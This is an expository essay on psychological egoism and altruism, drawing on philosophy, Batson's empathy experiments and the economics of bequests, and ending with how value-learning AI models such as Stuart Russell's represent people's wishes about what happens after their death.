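On this argument, a father who is delighted to hear that his daughter is happy must already have wanted her to be happy. Butler adds that people who cared only about their own happiness would have nothing to be happy about. Moran compares this with a remark by the philosopher John Rawls about perfect altruists. If two people each want only for the other's wants to be satisfied, neither gives the other anything to provide.

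The argument has well-known gaps. Step 2 is false of some pleasures, since the smell of lilac can please someone who wasn't wanting it. Step 3 has a more serious fault, which the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out in *Unto Others* (1998). A hungry man wants food before he enjoys it, but his desire is still instrumental if he wants the food *because* he expects to enjoy it. Similarly, a father might want his daughter to be happy because he has learned that her happiness cheers him up.

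Even if the argument worked, it would refute only hedonism, since someone might want fame for its own sake and care about nobody. Butler accepts that love of one's neighbour is no more disinterested than ambition or revenge, because each aims at something other than one's own happiness. Still, this removes a prejudice against counting another person's good among the things people pursue for their own sake. Moran includes twelve-tone music and raw shellfish among those things, and finds it arbitrary to allow them while ruling out another person's good.

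Butler also distinguishes love of one's neighbour as a virtue, which is gratified by the awareness of having tried to do good, from the same love as a natural affection, which is gratified only when the other person benefits. The benefit can come after the benefactor's death, when that awareness has ended.

### Hume's mother and Broad's father

Hume used examples to argue against egoism. In an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asks what interest a mother can be pursuing when she ruins her health nursing her sick child and then "languishes and dies of grief" after it dies. The child's death relieved her of the nursing, so a wish to be rid of that burden can't explain her grief.

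An egoist might answer that she nursed the child to avoid grief, but would then have to explain why she would grieve. Hume thinks the obvious explanation is that she loved the child. He distrusts theories that trace tenderness to a subtle calculation of self-interest, and compares them to the idea that tiny wheels and springs, like those of a watch, could move a loaded wagon. People do hide selfish motives from themselves, but usually simple ones. A man grieving for a friend who was also his patron may overlook how much he misses the patronage. But the loss of patronage cannot explain his grief for a friend who depended on him.

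Hume also mentions people who want a friend to do well even though absence or death will prevent them from sharing in it. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave such wishes more weight in a 1950 essay on egoism. A man who is certain that he won't survive death may still go without things so that his wife and children will have enough to live on afterwards. He can't be looking forward to enjoying their security. Broad granted that the man probably wouldn't do as much for another man's family, but this shows that his concern depends on the relationship, not that the relationship is its purpose.

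Egoists have trouble explaining wishes like this because most egoistic explanations of kindness rely on a later reward. Someone who helps a neighbour may get help in return or enjoy seeing the neighbour recover, but a man who has died can do neither. Some people expect a reward in heaven, which In-Mind's *Altruism* lists among the possible selfish motives of soldiers who throw themselves on grenades. The man in Broad's example expects no afterlife, so he can't have this motive.

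The egoist's best answer is that the reward comes before death. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once gave alms to a beggar, and a clergyman asked whether he would have done so without Christ's command. According to *Egoism and Altruism*, Hobbes replied that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own at seeing it. Similarly, a father may lie awake worrying that his children will be poor after he dies. He sleeps better once he has made a will, and on this account that is why he made it.

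This explains the father's behaviour without supposing that he expects to benefit after he dies. It has trouble with the dying father who can choose between his children's safety and a false belief that they are safe, because only the belief comforts him. The comfort also seems to depend on a prior wish for the children to be safe, as the Epicurean father's hope does. But the egoist can reply, as in the lilac example, that evolution or upbringing has simply made the thought of safe children pleasant.

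If he only wants comfort, though, a sleeping pill should work just as well. An experiment could test this by giving people an easier way to stop feeling bad about someone's trouble and seeing whether they still help.

### Watching Elaine

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues have run experiments of this kind since the early 1980s to test the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which is that empathic concern produces an ultimate desire for another person's welfare. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) defines empathic concern as an "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need". Batson contrasts it with personal distress, which includes feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

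Many studies have found that people who feel empathy are more likely to help. This doesn't settle whether they value others as ends, because empathy could also produce selfish motives. Empathy might be unpleasant, and people might help to make it stop. Or they might expect more blame for ignoring someone they feel for, or more pleasure from helping them.

In 1981 Batson and his colleagues published a test of the first explanation. Forty-four female students each watched a videotape of an actress playing Elaine, a student who received electric shocks at random intervals while working on a task. They believed they were watching a real student live. After two trials Elaine told the assistant that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant suggested that the student watching might take her place.

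To raise or lower empathy, the experimenters gave each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the observers, the answers closely matched their own, which earlier research suggested would increase empathy. For the others, the answers were very different. To make escape easy or hard, the experimenters told some observers that they could leave at once if they refused, and the rest that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused.

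If empathic observers want only to stop feeling bad, they should often leave when leaving is easy. If they want Elaine to stop suffering, they should help whether or not leaving is easy, because leaving would not end her suffering. Both theories predict that observers with little empathy will help less when they can easily leave. The table gives the percentage of observers who offered to take the shocks, with 11 observers in each cell.

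| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy escape** | 18% | 91% |
| **Difficult escape** | 64% | 82% |

Among observers with little empathy, seven of 11 offered to help when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only two of 11 did when they could leave. Empathic observers helped at similar rates in both conditions, 82% and 91%, a meaningless difference of one person. Among observers who could leave, 91% of the empathic ones helped, compared with 18% of the others, which is a large difference even for groups this small.

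Further experiments varied escape in another way and used another person in need, and they gave the same pattern. In one study designed to break this pattern, the experimenters told observers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even empathic observers tended to leave if they easily could. This is compatible with altruism, because a real desire for someone's good can be outweighed by a stronger desire to avoid pain. It also suggests that the concern these experiments produce for a stranger is limited, and much weaker than a mother's love for her child in Hume's example.

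Leaving the room does not always end the distress, and Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein suggested that empathic observers might help because they expected the memory of Elaine to keep troubling them. Stocks and colleagues (2009) therefore varied how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. More empathic participants still helped at higher rates than less empathic ones when they expected to forget about the person. One of the two experiments also suggested that wanting to escape such thoughts may be a separate motive for helping, so people may well help both for this reason and out of concern for the person.

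### Blame, guilt and good news

Batson and his colleagues tested the other egoistic explanations in much the same way, by removing the supposed benefit to the helper and checking whether empathic people still helped.

A 1986 study tested whether empathic people help because they fear other people's disapproval. Participants read two notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how she felt, and others to concentrate objectively on how she got her message across. Participants then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. In the public condition, the experimenter also read the notes, and Janet would learn of any refusal. In the private condition, the notes and the participant's answer went into sealed envelopes, and Janet would never know that anyone had asked. If empathic people help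 to avoid disapproval, privacy should have removed the effect of empathy. But participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time in both conditions.

Guilt is harder to exclude, because people can't hide a refusal from themselves. In experiments published in 1988, Batson and his colleagues gave some participants a good excuse not to help, such as evidence that most people asked before them had refused. Such an excuse should ease the conscience of someone who wants only to avoid guilt. Participants with little empathy helped less when they had the excuse, but it made little difference to those with more empathy.

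Another of these experiments tested what people were thinking about as they decided whether to help. Participants named the ink colours of printed words, which people do more slowly when a word's meaning distracts them. Among empathic participants, those who were slower on words about the victim's need were more likely to help. Slowness on words about guilt or praise was not linked to more helping.

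People might also help for the pleasure of having done a good deed, a form of what economists call warm glow. If so, they should be less pleased when the victim's troubles end without their help. Batson and his colleagues told some participants that the person they had expected to help was already out of danger. Empathic participants were about as pleased by this as by helping, which makes sense if they wanted the person to be safe and did not mind who helped.

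A last possibility is that empathic people help so that they can share in the victim's happiness when things improve. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, only some participants expected to hear whether their help had worked. In the other two, participants were told that a person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being better off later, then chose whether to hear more about that person. People who want to share in good news should be most eager to help when they expect to hear the result, and most eager to hear more when good news is likely. None of the three experiments produced results that fit these predictions.

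Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, described the support for their hypothesis as impressive. Most of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since become wary of small studies. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) announced their plan in advance, tested the link between empathy and helping with 680 people online, and found clear support for it. But the argument against egoism also depends on the older experiments that separated one motive from another.

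### Objections to the experiments

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that people who feel close to someone partly merge that person with themselves. Helping the other person would then be a way of helping oneself. To measure merging, they asked participants to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how much they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and the other person.

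The objection needs people to believe that they are the person they help, and these measures don't show that. If Sophia saves money at 30 to live on at 70, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. Someone who picks two overlapping circles may feel similar or close to a friend, but does not believe that they *are* the friend. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that anyone who really believed they existed in two separate bodies would be delusional. If Ana believed that she and Ben were the same person, she ought to expect to survive her own death for as long as he lives.

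Cialdini and colleagues also made the more modest claim that feelings of oneness predict helping and that empathy adds nothing to the prediction. Batson and colleagues found faults in the method, and the effect of empathy on helping reappeared in two experiments designed to avoid those faults.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection that nobody has tested thoroughly. A sealed envelope hides a refusal from Janet, but many people believe that a god watches what they do and punishes those who ignore the needy. If they also think the punishment is more likely when they feel empathy, they will help in private for selfish reasons. Running the private condition with committed atheists would be one way to check this.

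Batson's method also rules out selfish motives one at a time, so an egoist can suggest that a different one was at work in each experiment. Observers who could have left Elaine might still have felt guilty, while participants with a good excuse might still have wanted to stop feeling distressed. Batson thinks that no combination of the known egoistic explanations fits all the results. Egoism also becomes less believable the more of these explanations it has to combine, and the more conveniently each applies where another fails.

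Some of the remaining explanations for helping are neither egoistic nor altruistic. A person may help to uphold a principle such as fairness, a motive Batson calls principlism, or to follow the customs of their society. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) suggest that some helping comes from habit or inherited reflexes, without any ultimate desire. The encyclopedia concludes that Batson has made a strong case against many forms of egoism but has not yet shown that altruism is true.

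That seems a fair assessment of what the experiments prove. Altruism is still the most natural explanation of the results as a whole, because an explanation based on customs and habits would have to assume that these apply mainly to people one feels for, and that they somehow slow people's responses to words about the victim's need.

### Recipients who outlive the helper

Participants believed that Elaine and Janet were alive and in need that week, and they expected to go on living themselves. The experiments can therefore show, at most, that people sometimes want a living person's good for that person's sake. They cannot show whether this concern extends to what happens after the helper's own death, because a participant whose concern for Janet depended on their own survival would have offered her the same hours as one whose concern did not.

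The results bear indirectly on wishes about what happens after one's own death. Death prevents a benefactor from receiving thanks, learning how things turned out, or being troubled by the memory of someone in need. The experimenters removed each of these in turn, and empathic people went on helping. Someone who would help Janet without hearing what became of her has at least one of the attitudes needed to provide for others after one's own death. But the participant would still be alive when Janet benefited, and no experiment of this type could change that.

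A better test would vary how long the helper expects to live. Suppose making a will gives a father one unit of comfort a day. With ten years left, he can expect about 3,650 units, but with one day left, only one. If he wants only comfort, he should usually take much less trouble over a will on his last day than ten years earlier. If he wants his children to be safe, being close to death gives him no reason to take less trouble. The comparison would need care, because worry may intensify as death approaches, and money is less useful to someone with little time left to spend it.

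The experiments are also more relevant to some posthumous wishes than to others. They produced empathy by giving participants a particular person to think about, with a name, a story and sometimes a face. Ana can feel such empathy for Ben and imagine his life after her death. Nobody today can learn about a particular person who will be alive in 3012, so DataPacRat's wish for thinking beings to exist then probably depends less on empathy and may have more to do with principle.

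### Sober and Wilson on parental care

Sober and Wilson thought that Batson's experiments had left the matter open, and offered an evolutionary argument instead. Their argument concerns psychological altruism, which means wanting another's good for its own sake. Biologists use "altruism" for behaviour that lowers an organism's own fitness and raises another's. This requires no desires, so even a plant could be altruistic in the biological sense. A mother who wants her child's good for its own sake is a psychological altruist, but she usually increases her own fitness by looking after the child.

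Sober and Wilson ask what sort of mind natural selection would have given parents who needed to look after their young. A hedonistic parent feels distress when she believes her child is in trouble, and she helps because she wants the distress to stop. If a parent instead has an ultimate desire for her child to do well, the belief that the child is in trouble is enough to move her. The hedonist's care also depends on her distress, so she will neglect the child if she ever fails to feel it or finds an easier way to relieve it.

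A third possible parent has both motives, and will help if either of them works. Suppose, for illustration, that each motive fails independently on 10% of the occasions when the child needs help. The hedonist then neglects the child on 10% of occasions, and the parent with two motives on only 1%:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Sober and Wilson add that an ultimate desire for the child's welfare would not have been hard for evolution to produce, or have taken much energy to maintain, in creatures that already had beliefs and desires about their young. They conclude that selection probably gave parents both motives, which would make psychological egoism false.

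The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that a hedonist need not be so unreliable. Sober and Wilson assume that the hedonistic parent has to believe that helping will relieve her distress, and that experience might lead her to give up this belief. But evolution could have fixed the belief so firmly that no experience would change it, much as people still see an optical illusion after they learn that it is one. Selection might also have made the distress so strong and dependable that a second motive added very little. The 1% figure also requires the two motives to fail independently, but both would fail if the parent did not notice that the child was in trouble.

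Studies of very young children are sometimes taken as support for inborn altruism. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, without being asked, even if they have to leave a new toy. They also found that rewarding 20-month-olds for helping made them less likely to help later, which would be surprising if they had been helping for a reward. These studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's, and the children may have learned earlier that helping pleases adults. But children this young probably do little to manage their reputations.

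Sober and Wilson's argument may also apply to parents who expect to die. A hedonistic parent's care is least reliable when she is about to die, because she has little future distress to avoid. A parent who wants her child to do well for its own sake doesn't have this weakness, unless her desire is conditional on her own survival. However, natural selection may have had little opportunity to act on this difference, since for most of evolutionary history a dying parent could do little for the young she left behind.

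## What wills and bequests show

A mother who saves money for her daughter to inherit goes without things during her life, and the daughter benefits only after the mother dies. Bequests can therefore test whether people care what happens to others after their own death, which Batson's experiments could not do because their participants expected to go on living. Economists also have data on thousands of families, whereas the dispute about Epicurus relied on a single will.

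A person's choice of heir is weak evidence of how much they care about that heir, because the choice requires almost no sacrifice. Nobody can spend money after death, so even a woman who only slightly prefers that her niece get the money rather than the state has a reason to name the niece in her will. She does make a sacrifice when she saves the money instead of spending it on herself. Economists have therefore mostly studied how much people spend and save in old age, and how their gifts and bequests respond to other people's circumstances.

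### Four explanations of an estate

In *Bequests*, an overview of this research, Horioka (2025) divides bequests into accidental, altruistic and selfish ones, where "selfish" means that the giver wants something in return. Economists also discuss a fourth explanation, warm glow, a name popularised by James Andreoni. They use a different formula for the giver's utility under each explanation.

Suppose that a widow called Ruth has one daughter, Leah. Ruth spends *c* on herself and leaves a bequest of *B*, and Leah has *y* of her own. If Ruth is altruistic, Leah's welfare enters the formula:

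U = u(c) + α × v(y + B)

The functions *u* and *v* convert money into welfare, and α is the weight Ruth gives to Leah's welfare. Ruth wants Leah to be well off and does not mind whether the money comes from herself or elsewhere. This is how an economist would normally describe someone who values her daughter as an end.

If warm glow moves Ruth, the amount she gives enters the formula instead:

U = u(c) + g(B)

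Ruth gives for her own sake. She wants to have been generous, and leaving money to her daughter Leah would please her just as much if Leah were already rich.

On the exchange explanation, Ruth promises a bequest to get attention while she is alive:

U = u(c) + w(a), where *a* is the number of Leah's visits and depends on the promised *B*

Here Ruth values Leah as a means to company, even if she values the company itself as an end.

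Finally, the estate may be an accident. Ruth saves because she might live for a long time, and Leah gets whatever Ruth did not live to spend. If *p* is Ruth's chance of surviving into a later period, the formula is:

U = u(c₁) + p × u(c₂)

Neither Leah nor the bequest appears in it. An accidental estate is not evidence that Ruth values Leah in any way, but it doesn't rule it out.

### One estate with four possible causes

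Suppose Ruth has $300,000, Leah has $100,000, and savings earn no interest. Suppose also that welfare rises with the logarithm of money, so doubling someone's money always adds the same amount of welfare. For the first three formulas, Ruth knows she will live exactly ten more years.

- **Altruism:** Ruth gives Leah's welfare the same weight as her own (α = 1). She splits the family's $400,000 equally, so she spends $200,000 and leaves $100,000.
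- **Warm glow:** Ruth maximises ln(c) + 0.5 × ln(B). With logarithms, she divides her money in proportion to the weights, 1 to 0.5, and leaves $100,000.
- **Exchange:** Leah visits once for every $1,000 that Ruth promises, and Ruth maximises ln(c) + 0.5 × ln(a). She promises $100,000 and gets 100 visits.
- **Accident:** Ruth is sure to live ten years and has a 50% chance of living another ten. She maximises ln(c₁) + 0.5 × ln(c₂), so she spends $200,000 in the first decade and keeps $100,000 for the second. If she dies after ten years, Leah inherits $100,000.

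Nobody could distinguish the four versions of Ruth by their spending and the size of their estates alone. All the formulas except the one for altruism are the same sum with different letters. But the formulas give different predictions when something changes. The table shows the estate, in thousands of dollars, that each version of Ruth would leave if she died after ten years.

| Change | Altruism | Warm glow | Exchange | Accident |
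|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leah has $50,000 more | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $50,000 of Leah's money goes to Ruth | 150 | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| Leah cannot find out about the bequest in advance | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ruth can buy a fair annuity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A secret bequest can't encourage visits, so a mother who wants only visits would spend the money on herself. An annuity pays its owner an income for life and nothing afterwards. If Ruth has a 50% chance of reaching a second decade, $100,000 is a fair price for an annuity that pays her $200,000 if she reaches it. If she saves only for her own old age, she will put all her savings into the annuity and leave nothing. The other three versions of Ruth know when they will die, so they have no use for an annuity.

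Having no children should also affect how much people save, though the prediction is less exact. If people left estates only by accident, childless people would save as much as parents in similar circumstances. If people saved only for their children, the childless would spend more. But people without children may still want to leave money to someone else, as Ana might to Ben.

Only a change in Leah's own money can distinguish altruism from warm glow. The other changes can show that Ruth wants to leave an estate, but not whether she wants to do so for Leah's sake.

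### Whether parents buy attention

Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) developed the exchange explanation in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*. In their model, a parent keeps wealth in forms that heirs can inherit, such as a house rather than a pension that stops at death, and makes each heir's share depend on how that heir behaves. The model predicts that children will give more attention to parents with more wealth to leave. According to Horioka, the data on American families showed that children did visit or call more often if their parents had more bequeathable wealth. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that bequests often pay for services.

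However, the conclusion about why parents leave money rests on evidence about what children do. Leah might visit hoping to get the house, although Ruth would have left it to her anyway. Or Ruth may have saved more because Leah's visits made her fonder of Leah. Secret bequests would be a better test, but data on them is hard to collect.

Later American studies of visits have had mixed results, but the evidence from Japan is stronger. Horioka reports that Japanese people are more likely to live with or near their elderly parents, or to care for them, if they expect a bequest. Based on survey answers, Horioka classifies 67% of respondents in the United States and 76% in India as having an altruistic bequest motive, but only 37% in China and 34% in Japan. Selfish motives were most common in Japan, at 65%.

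Horioka's definition of "selfish" includes wanting care in old age and wanting an heir to carry on the family line or business. A shopkeeper who leaves his shop to whichever son will keep it open may value that son mainly as a means. Yet like the mathematician who wants people to remember her theorem, he cares about something that will happen after his death, though he will gain nothing from it then. So even in a country where most bequests are selfish in this sense, many people may care what happens after they die.

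Public insurance for long-term care offers another way to check whether parents leave bequests in exchange for care, because it lets them rely less on their children. Horioka expects it to reduce such bequests and leave altruistic ones unchanged. Japan introduced this kind of insurance in 2000.

### People with and without children

If people save to leave money to their children, parents should spend their savings more slowly than childless people. *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (Hurd, 1987) followed the same elderly Americans over ten years and found that they ran down their wealth, which did not support a bequest motive.

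Falling wealth after retirement does not rule out a bequest motive. Hurd's earlier working paper, *Savings and Bequests* (1986), shows that even people who want to leave a bequest will usually run down their wealth after they retire, unless they are rich. Comparing people with children to childless people is more informative. A bequest motive should make people with children spend their wealth more slowly, but they spent it faster, even after Hurd allowed for differences in income and initial wealth. Hurd's 1989 study did detect a bequest motive, but it was too weak to matter economically.

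These tests assume that all parents and no childless people want to leave money. Kopczuk and Lupton (2005) dropped that assumption in *To Leave or Not To Leave*. They used surveys from 1995 to 2000 to compare spending among single, retired Americans aged about 70 and over who had similar wealth, income and life expectancy. Their model has two spending patterns, one with a bequest motive and one without, and they used it to estimate how common each is from what people spent.

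When Kopczuk and Lupton put Hurd's assumption back in, the model predicted that parents would spend only 0.2% less because of a bequest motive. Without the assumption, they found that about three-quarters of the sample had a bequest motive, which reduced spending by about 25% on average. The motive was present in 79% of people with children and 63% of those without. They estimated that people in the sample would leave 78% of their wealth to others and that a bequest motive accounted for 53% of what they left, or about 41% of their wealth (0.78 × 0.53). Most of the rest would be left by accident.

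Hurd's comparison may therefore have failed to find a bequest motive because the motive is common in both groups. This explanation is reasonable, but Kopczuk and Lupton's method infers a bequest motive from low spending, and people may also spend little because they enjoy being wealthy or fear medical bills. Kopczuk and Lupton checked for the fear of medical bills in several ways and found, for example, that people with private health insurance were no less likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive. They could not rule out a wish for status as a reason for low spending.

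The study also looked for signs of altruism and exchange. Parents who were better off than their children seemed more likely to have a bequest motive, as altruism predicts, and so did parents with more children living within ten miles, as exchange predicts. Neither result was statistically significant. The motive may still be altruistic in many families, but this study cannot show this.

### Saving for heirs or for a long life

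Economists find it hard to tell whether people save to leave a bequest or as a precaution, because the same dollar can serve both purposes. Money that Ruth keeps for a nursing home goes to Leah if Ruth never needs one. Annuities and insurance help to separate the two motives, since they protect Ruth without adding to what Leah inherits.

Most American retirees buy neither annuities nor long-term care insurance. In *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, Lockwood (2018) found that this behaviour fits well with models in which bequests are a luxury, which people provide for once they can live comfortably, and badly with models in which people care only about their own consumption. If Ruth cares only about herself, insurance is attractive because any savings she doesn't live to spend are wasted. If she also wants Leah to have money, those savings aren't wasted, and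 Ruth has less reason to pay an insurer.

This makes the line between accidental and intended bequests less sharp than the four formulas imply. Ruth may save $100,000 mainly for her own care and be glad that Leah will get whatever is left. The estate is then partly accidental, because Ruth would have preferred to secure her care for less money. But she still considered Leah's welfare when deciding how to save.

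In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues designed survey questions to separate the desire to leave a bequest from aversion to Medicaid, the American public programme that pays for care when people have little money left. They found that strong bequest motives were too common to ignore. Aversion to Medicaid was also widespread, and it helped to explain why many middle-class retirees spend so little.

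Lee and Tan (2019) estimated that retirees whose Social Security benefits rose left about half of the increase as bequests. But the share was about 20% across most of the wealth distribution and rose sharply only among the richest tenth. A 20% response does not prove a bequest motive, because in the worked example Ruth would leave a third of any extra money if she cared only about herself and died after ten years. Lee and Tan say that these estimates alone are not enough to distinguish saving for bequests from saving as a precaution.

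Two studies from 2025 use new evidence to separate saving for one's own old age from saving for heirs, and they reach very different figures. In *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, Kaji and Manresa (2025) looked at what people do when their health gets worse. Someone who now expects to die sooner has less reason to save for expensive care at 95, but as much reason as before to save for an heir. Among people with higher incomes, men who became ill ran down their savings much faster than men who stayed healthy, and the difference was smaller among women. This suggests that many of these men had been saving for a long life. But when Kaji and Manresa fitted a full model to data on 3,259 single retirees, bequest motives still explained 13% to 19% of late-life savings, among people with low incomes as well as the rich.

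Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2025), in *Saving Motives over the Life-Cycle*, estimated the strength of the bequest motive from decisions people make before or around retirement. A model with a strong bequest motive and one with a weak motive could explain equally well how fast retirees spend their wealth, if the weak motive was paired with a stronger fear of risk. The two models differed in how much people would save before retirement and when they would claim their pensions. For Americans born between 1936 and 1938, the pension was 80% of the full amount if they claimed at 62 and 132.5% if they waited until 70. Waiting is like buying an annuity, so people who want to leave money have less reason to do it. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm estimated that the bequest motive accounts for more than half of average wealth after age 50.

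The estimates of 13–19% and more than half are too far apart for an average to be useful. The studies cover different ages and households, and their results depend on what each model assumes about people's patience and fear of risk. Kaji and Manresa's range is similar to several other recent estimates for retirees, so it is probably the safer guide to saving in old age. Single people are also not typical. In *Optimal Investment in Annuities and Life Insurance for Retired Couples*, de Werd, Achou and Chau (2026) model couples who leave some of their wealth to others when the first spouse dies, leaving the surviving spouse with less. They find that this has a sizable effect on demand for annuities.

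None of these percentages measures how far people value their heirs as ends. In Kaji and Manresa's model, the utility of leaving an estate of size *e* is:

φ(e) = ϑ × (e + k)^(1 − ν) / (1 − ν)

Here ϑ is the strength of the motive, *k* makes bequests a luxury, and ν describes how averse the person is to risk. The formula, which is similar to the one Pashchenko and Porapakkarm use, has no term for who inherits or how well that person is doing. So it is closer to warm glow than to altruism, although Kaji and Manresa describe this line of research as identifying "altruistic preferences". A widow who wants a large estate as a monument to herself could have the same ϑ as one who wants her daughter to be safe.

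### The one-dollar test

The best-known test of altruism depends on a result in the third row of the table. If $50,000 of Leah's money goes to Ruth, an altruistic Ruth increases the bequest by exactly $50,000, because the family has as much money as before and she still thinks equal shares are best. The same holds if she gives Leah less weight, as long as she was already giving her some money. An altruistic parent should therefore give one more dollar of help for each dollar that moves from child to parent.

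Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1995), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this with an American survey of parents and their adult children. They estimated how much parents who were already giving money to a child would change the gift if their own income were a dollar higher and the child's a dollar lower, allowing for differences in altruism between families. The gift would rise by less than 13 cents, about 5 because the parents had more and about 8 because the child had less.

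These were gifts during life, so parents could have been planning to make up the difference in their wills, but the evidence on actual estates does not suggest that many do. Kopczuk and Lupton describe a 1996 study by Mark Wilhelm that linked estate tax records to the income tax returns of parents and children. Altruistic parents would be expected to leave more to a poorer child, but the records did not fit this prediction. In *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, Altonji and Villanueva estimated that parents pass on 2 to 3 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime resources in bequests and about 2 cents in gifts to adult children, compared with the 50 cents that an altruistic Ruth would pass on in the worked example.

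### What a failed test of altruism means

McGarry, in *Testing Parental Altruism*, shows that even altruistic parents can fail the one-dollar test if they use their children's current incomes to predict later ones. Suppose Leah loses $1,000 of salary this year. Ruth may take this as a sign that Leah will earn less in later years too, and save some of the money for when Leah needs it more. Her gift this year rises by less than $1,000, even though she cares about Leah as much as the formula requires.

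The formula also assumes that a parent who cares about her children cares only about how much each of them has to spend. If a father has a daughter who is a nurse and a son who is a banker, the formula says he should leave more to the nurse. He may instead leave them equal shares because he thinks the banker would take a smaller share as a sign that his father loved him less. In Wilhelm's records, his will would count as evidence against altruism, even though he values both children's feelings, and their getting on with each other after he dies, for their own sake.

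A parent may also leave a child less than the formula predicts because she believes a smaller inheritance is better for the child. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie thought great inherited wealth deadened a son's talents and energies. Horioka reports that most studies find people work less after receiving an inheritance or a large gift. A mother who shares Carnegie's worry may leave her money to a hospital and still value her son as an end.

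The failed tests refute a particular formula, but they do not show that parents value their children only as means. A response of 13 cents would be surprising if the child's situation made no difference to the parents. Valuing someone as an end also does not require giving them as much weight as oneself. Altonji and Villanueva's estimates suggest that parents give little weight to an adult child's spending, although the estimates leave out what parents spent raising the child.

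A will is poor evidence that a parent values a child as an end if equal shares, unequal shares and no bequest at all are each compatible with doing so. A fairer test would look at how parents respond to a lasting change that they know about and that more money would help with, such as a child's permanent disability. A parent who values the child as an end has a strong reason to leave that child more, while a parent who only enjoys giving has no such reason. A parent who leaves money in exchange for visits would, if anything, leave less to a child who can no longer visit.

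Even a parent who passed this test could have a selfish motive. Horioka defines an altruistic giver as one who "derives utility from his/her children's utility or consumption", and the formula for altruism also fits a mother who only wants to stop worrying about her daughter. She would leave the same amount in every row of the table as a mother who wants her daughter to be well off. Only a choice like the dying father's would distinguish the two mothers.

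Bequests are more useful for finding out whether concern for others stops at the giver's death. If Ana's concern for Ben is survival-conditional, she has no reason to leave him anything, so she should put whatever she needs for her own old age into an annuity. Most retirees do not do this, which Lockwood attributes to a wish to leave bequests. People avoid annuities for other reasons too, such as distrust of insurers or a wish to have cash at hand. But if someone gave freely to her children for years, was offered a fair annuity by a company she trusted, and still kept money back for them, it would be hard to say that she cared about them only until her death.

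## How value-learning models treat what follows a person's death

Economists who study bequests infer what people want from what they do. Some researchers in artificial intelligence do the same so that a machine can act on the result, and they call this value learning. Suppose such a machine has managed Ana's affairs for years and continues after she dies. Whether it then does anything for Ben depends on how its model represents what she wanted.

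### Rewards over a life and utility over histories

Many value-learning models use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns a number to each state of the world. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine maximises the sum of rewards it expects, with later rewards discounted. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.

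Suppose the model covers only Ana's lifetime. If *s* with a number stands for the state of the world in a given year, and *T* for the last year of her life, the total for a history *h* is:

G(h) = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T)

The states can include facts about Ben, so the sum need not reflect only selfish concerns. But it leaves out everything that happens to Ben after the person's death, as did the earlier sums that stopped there. A utility function over whole histories can include those later events.

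A modeller can extend the sum for centuries past *T*, but then the discount becomes important. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, a reward 1,000 years away has about 0.00004 of its full weight. A modeller might choose that discount for mathematical convenience, but it would imply that DataPacRat hardly cares whether there are thinking beings in 3012.

### Russell's two films

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes three principles for machines that learn what people want. The machines' only objective is to satisfy human preferences, they start out uncertain what those preferences are, and their ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The preferences cover everything a person might care about, "arbitrarily far into the future", so they include wishes about what happens after the person's death.

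His definition of a preference fits this position less well. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each a detailed virtual experience of a future life the viewer might lead, and either preferring one or being indifferent. But a film of Ana's life as she would experience it ends when she dies. If Ben's fortunes differ only after that, the two films are the same, and Ana has no basis for preferring either. The remedy is to extend the films past her death to show things she will never see, so that she compares histories of the world and not just lives she might lead.

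Russell also thinks that a preference is probably meaningless if it would make no difference to any actual or hypothetical choice. Ana's wish for Ben to flourish passes this test easily, because she can write a will. DataPacRat's wish passes too, though most of the evidence for it would have to come from hypothetical choices.

Russell mentions in a note that the people of 2019, many of whom will be long dead in 2099, might want to build machines that respect their 2019 preferences. The people alive in 2099 may want something else. A machine that represents both sets of wishes correctly still needs a rule for how much the wishes of the dead should count.

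### Another person's wellbeing in the formula

Russell represents concern for others with a simple equation. With Ana and Ben as the two people, it is:

U(Ana) = w(Ana) + C × w(Ben)

Here *w* is a person's intrinsic wellbeing, which includes warmth, safety and having enough to eat. *C* is the "caring factor". If it is positive, Ana will give up some of her own wellbeing for Ben's. If it is zero, she is completely selfish, and if it is negative, she gains from his misfortune. Some economists put Ben's overall utility in the formula instead of *w(Ben)*, but this can become circular, since his utility may depend on hers.

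The equation is based on the assumption that Ana values Ben's wellbeing as an end. Russell says robots should be aware that people may give for the warm glow, but he gives people the benefit of the doubt and assumes they really care.

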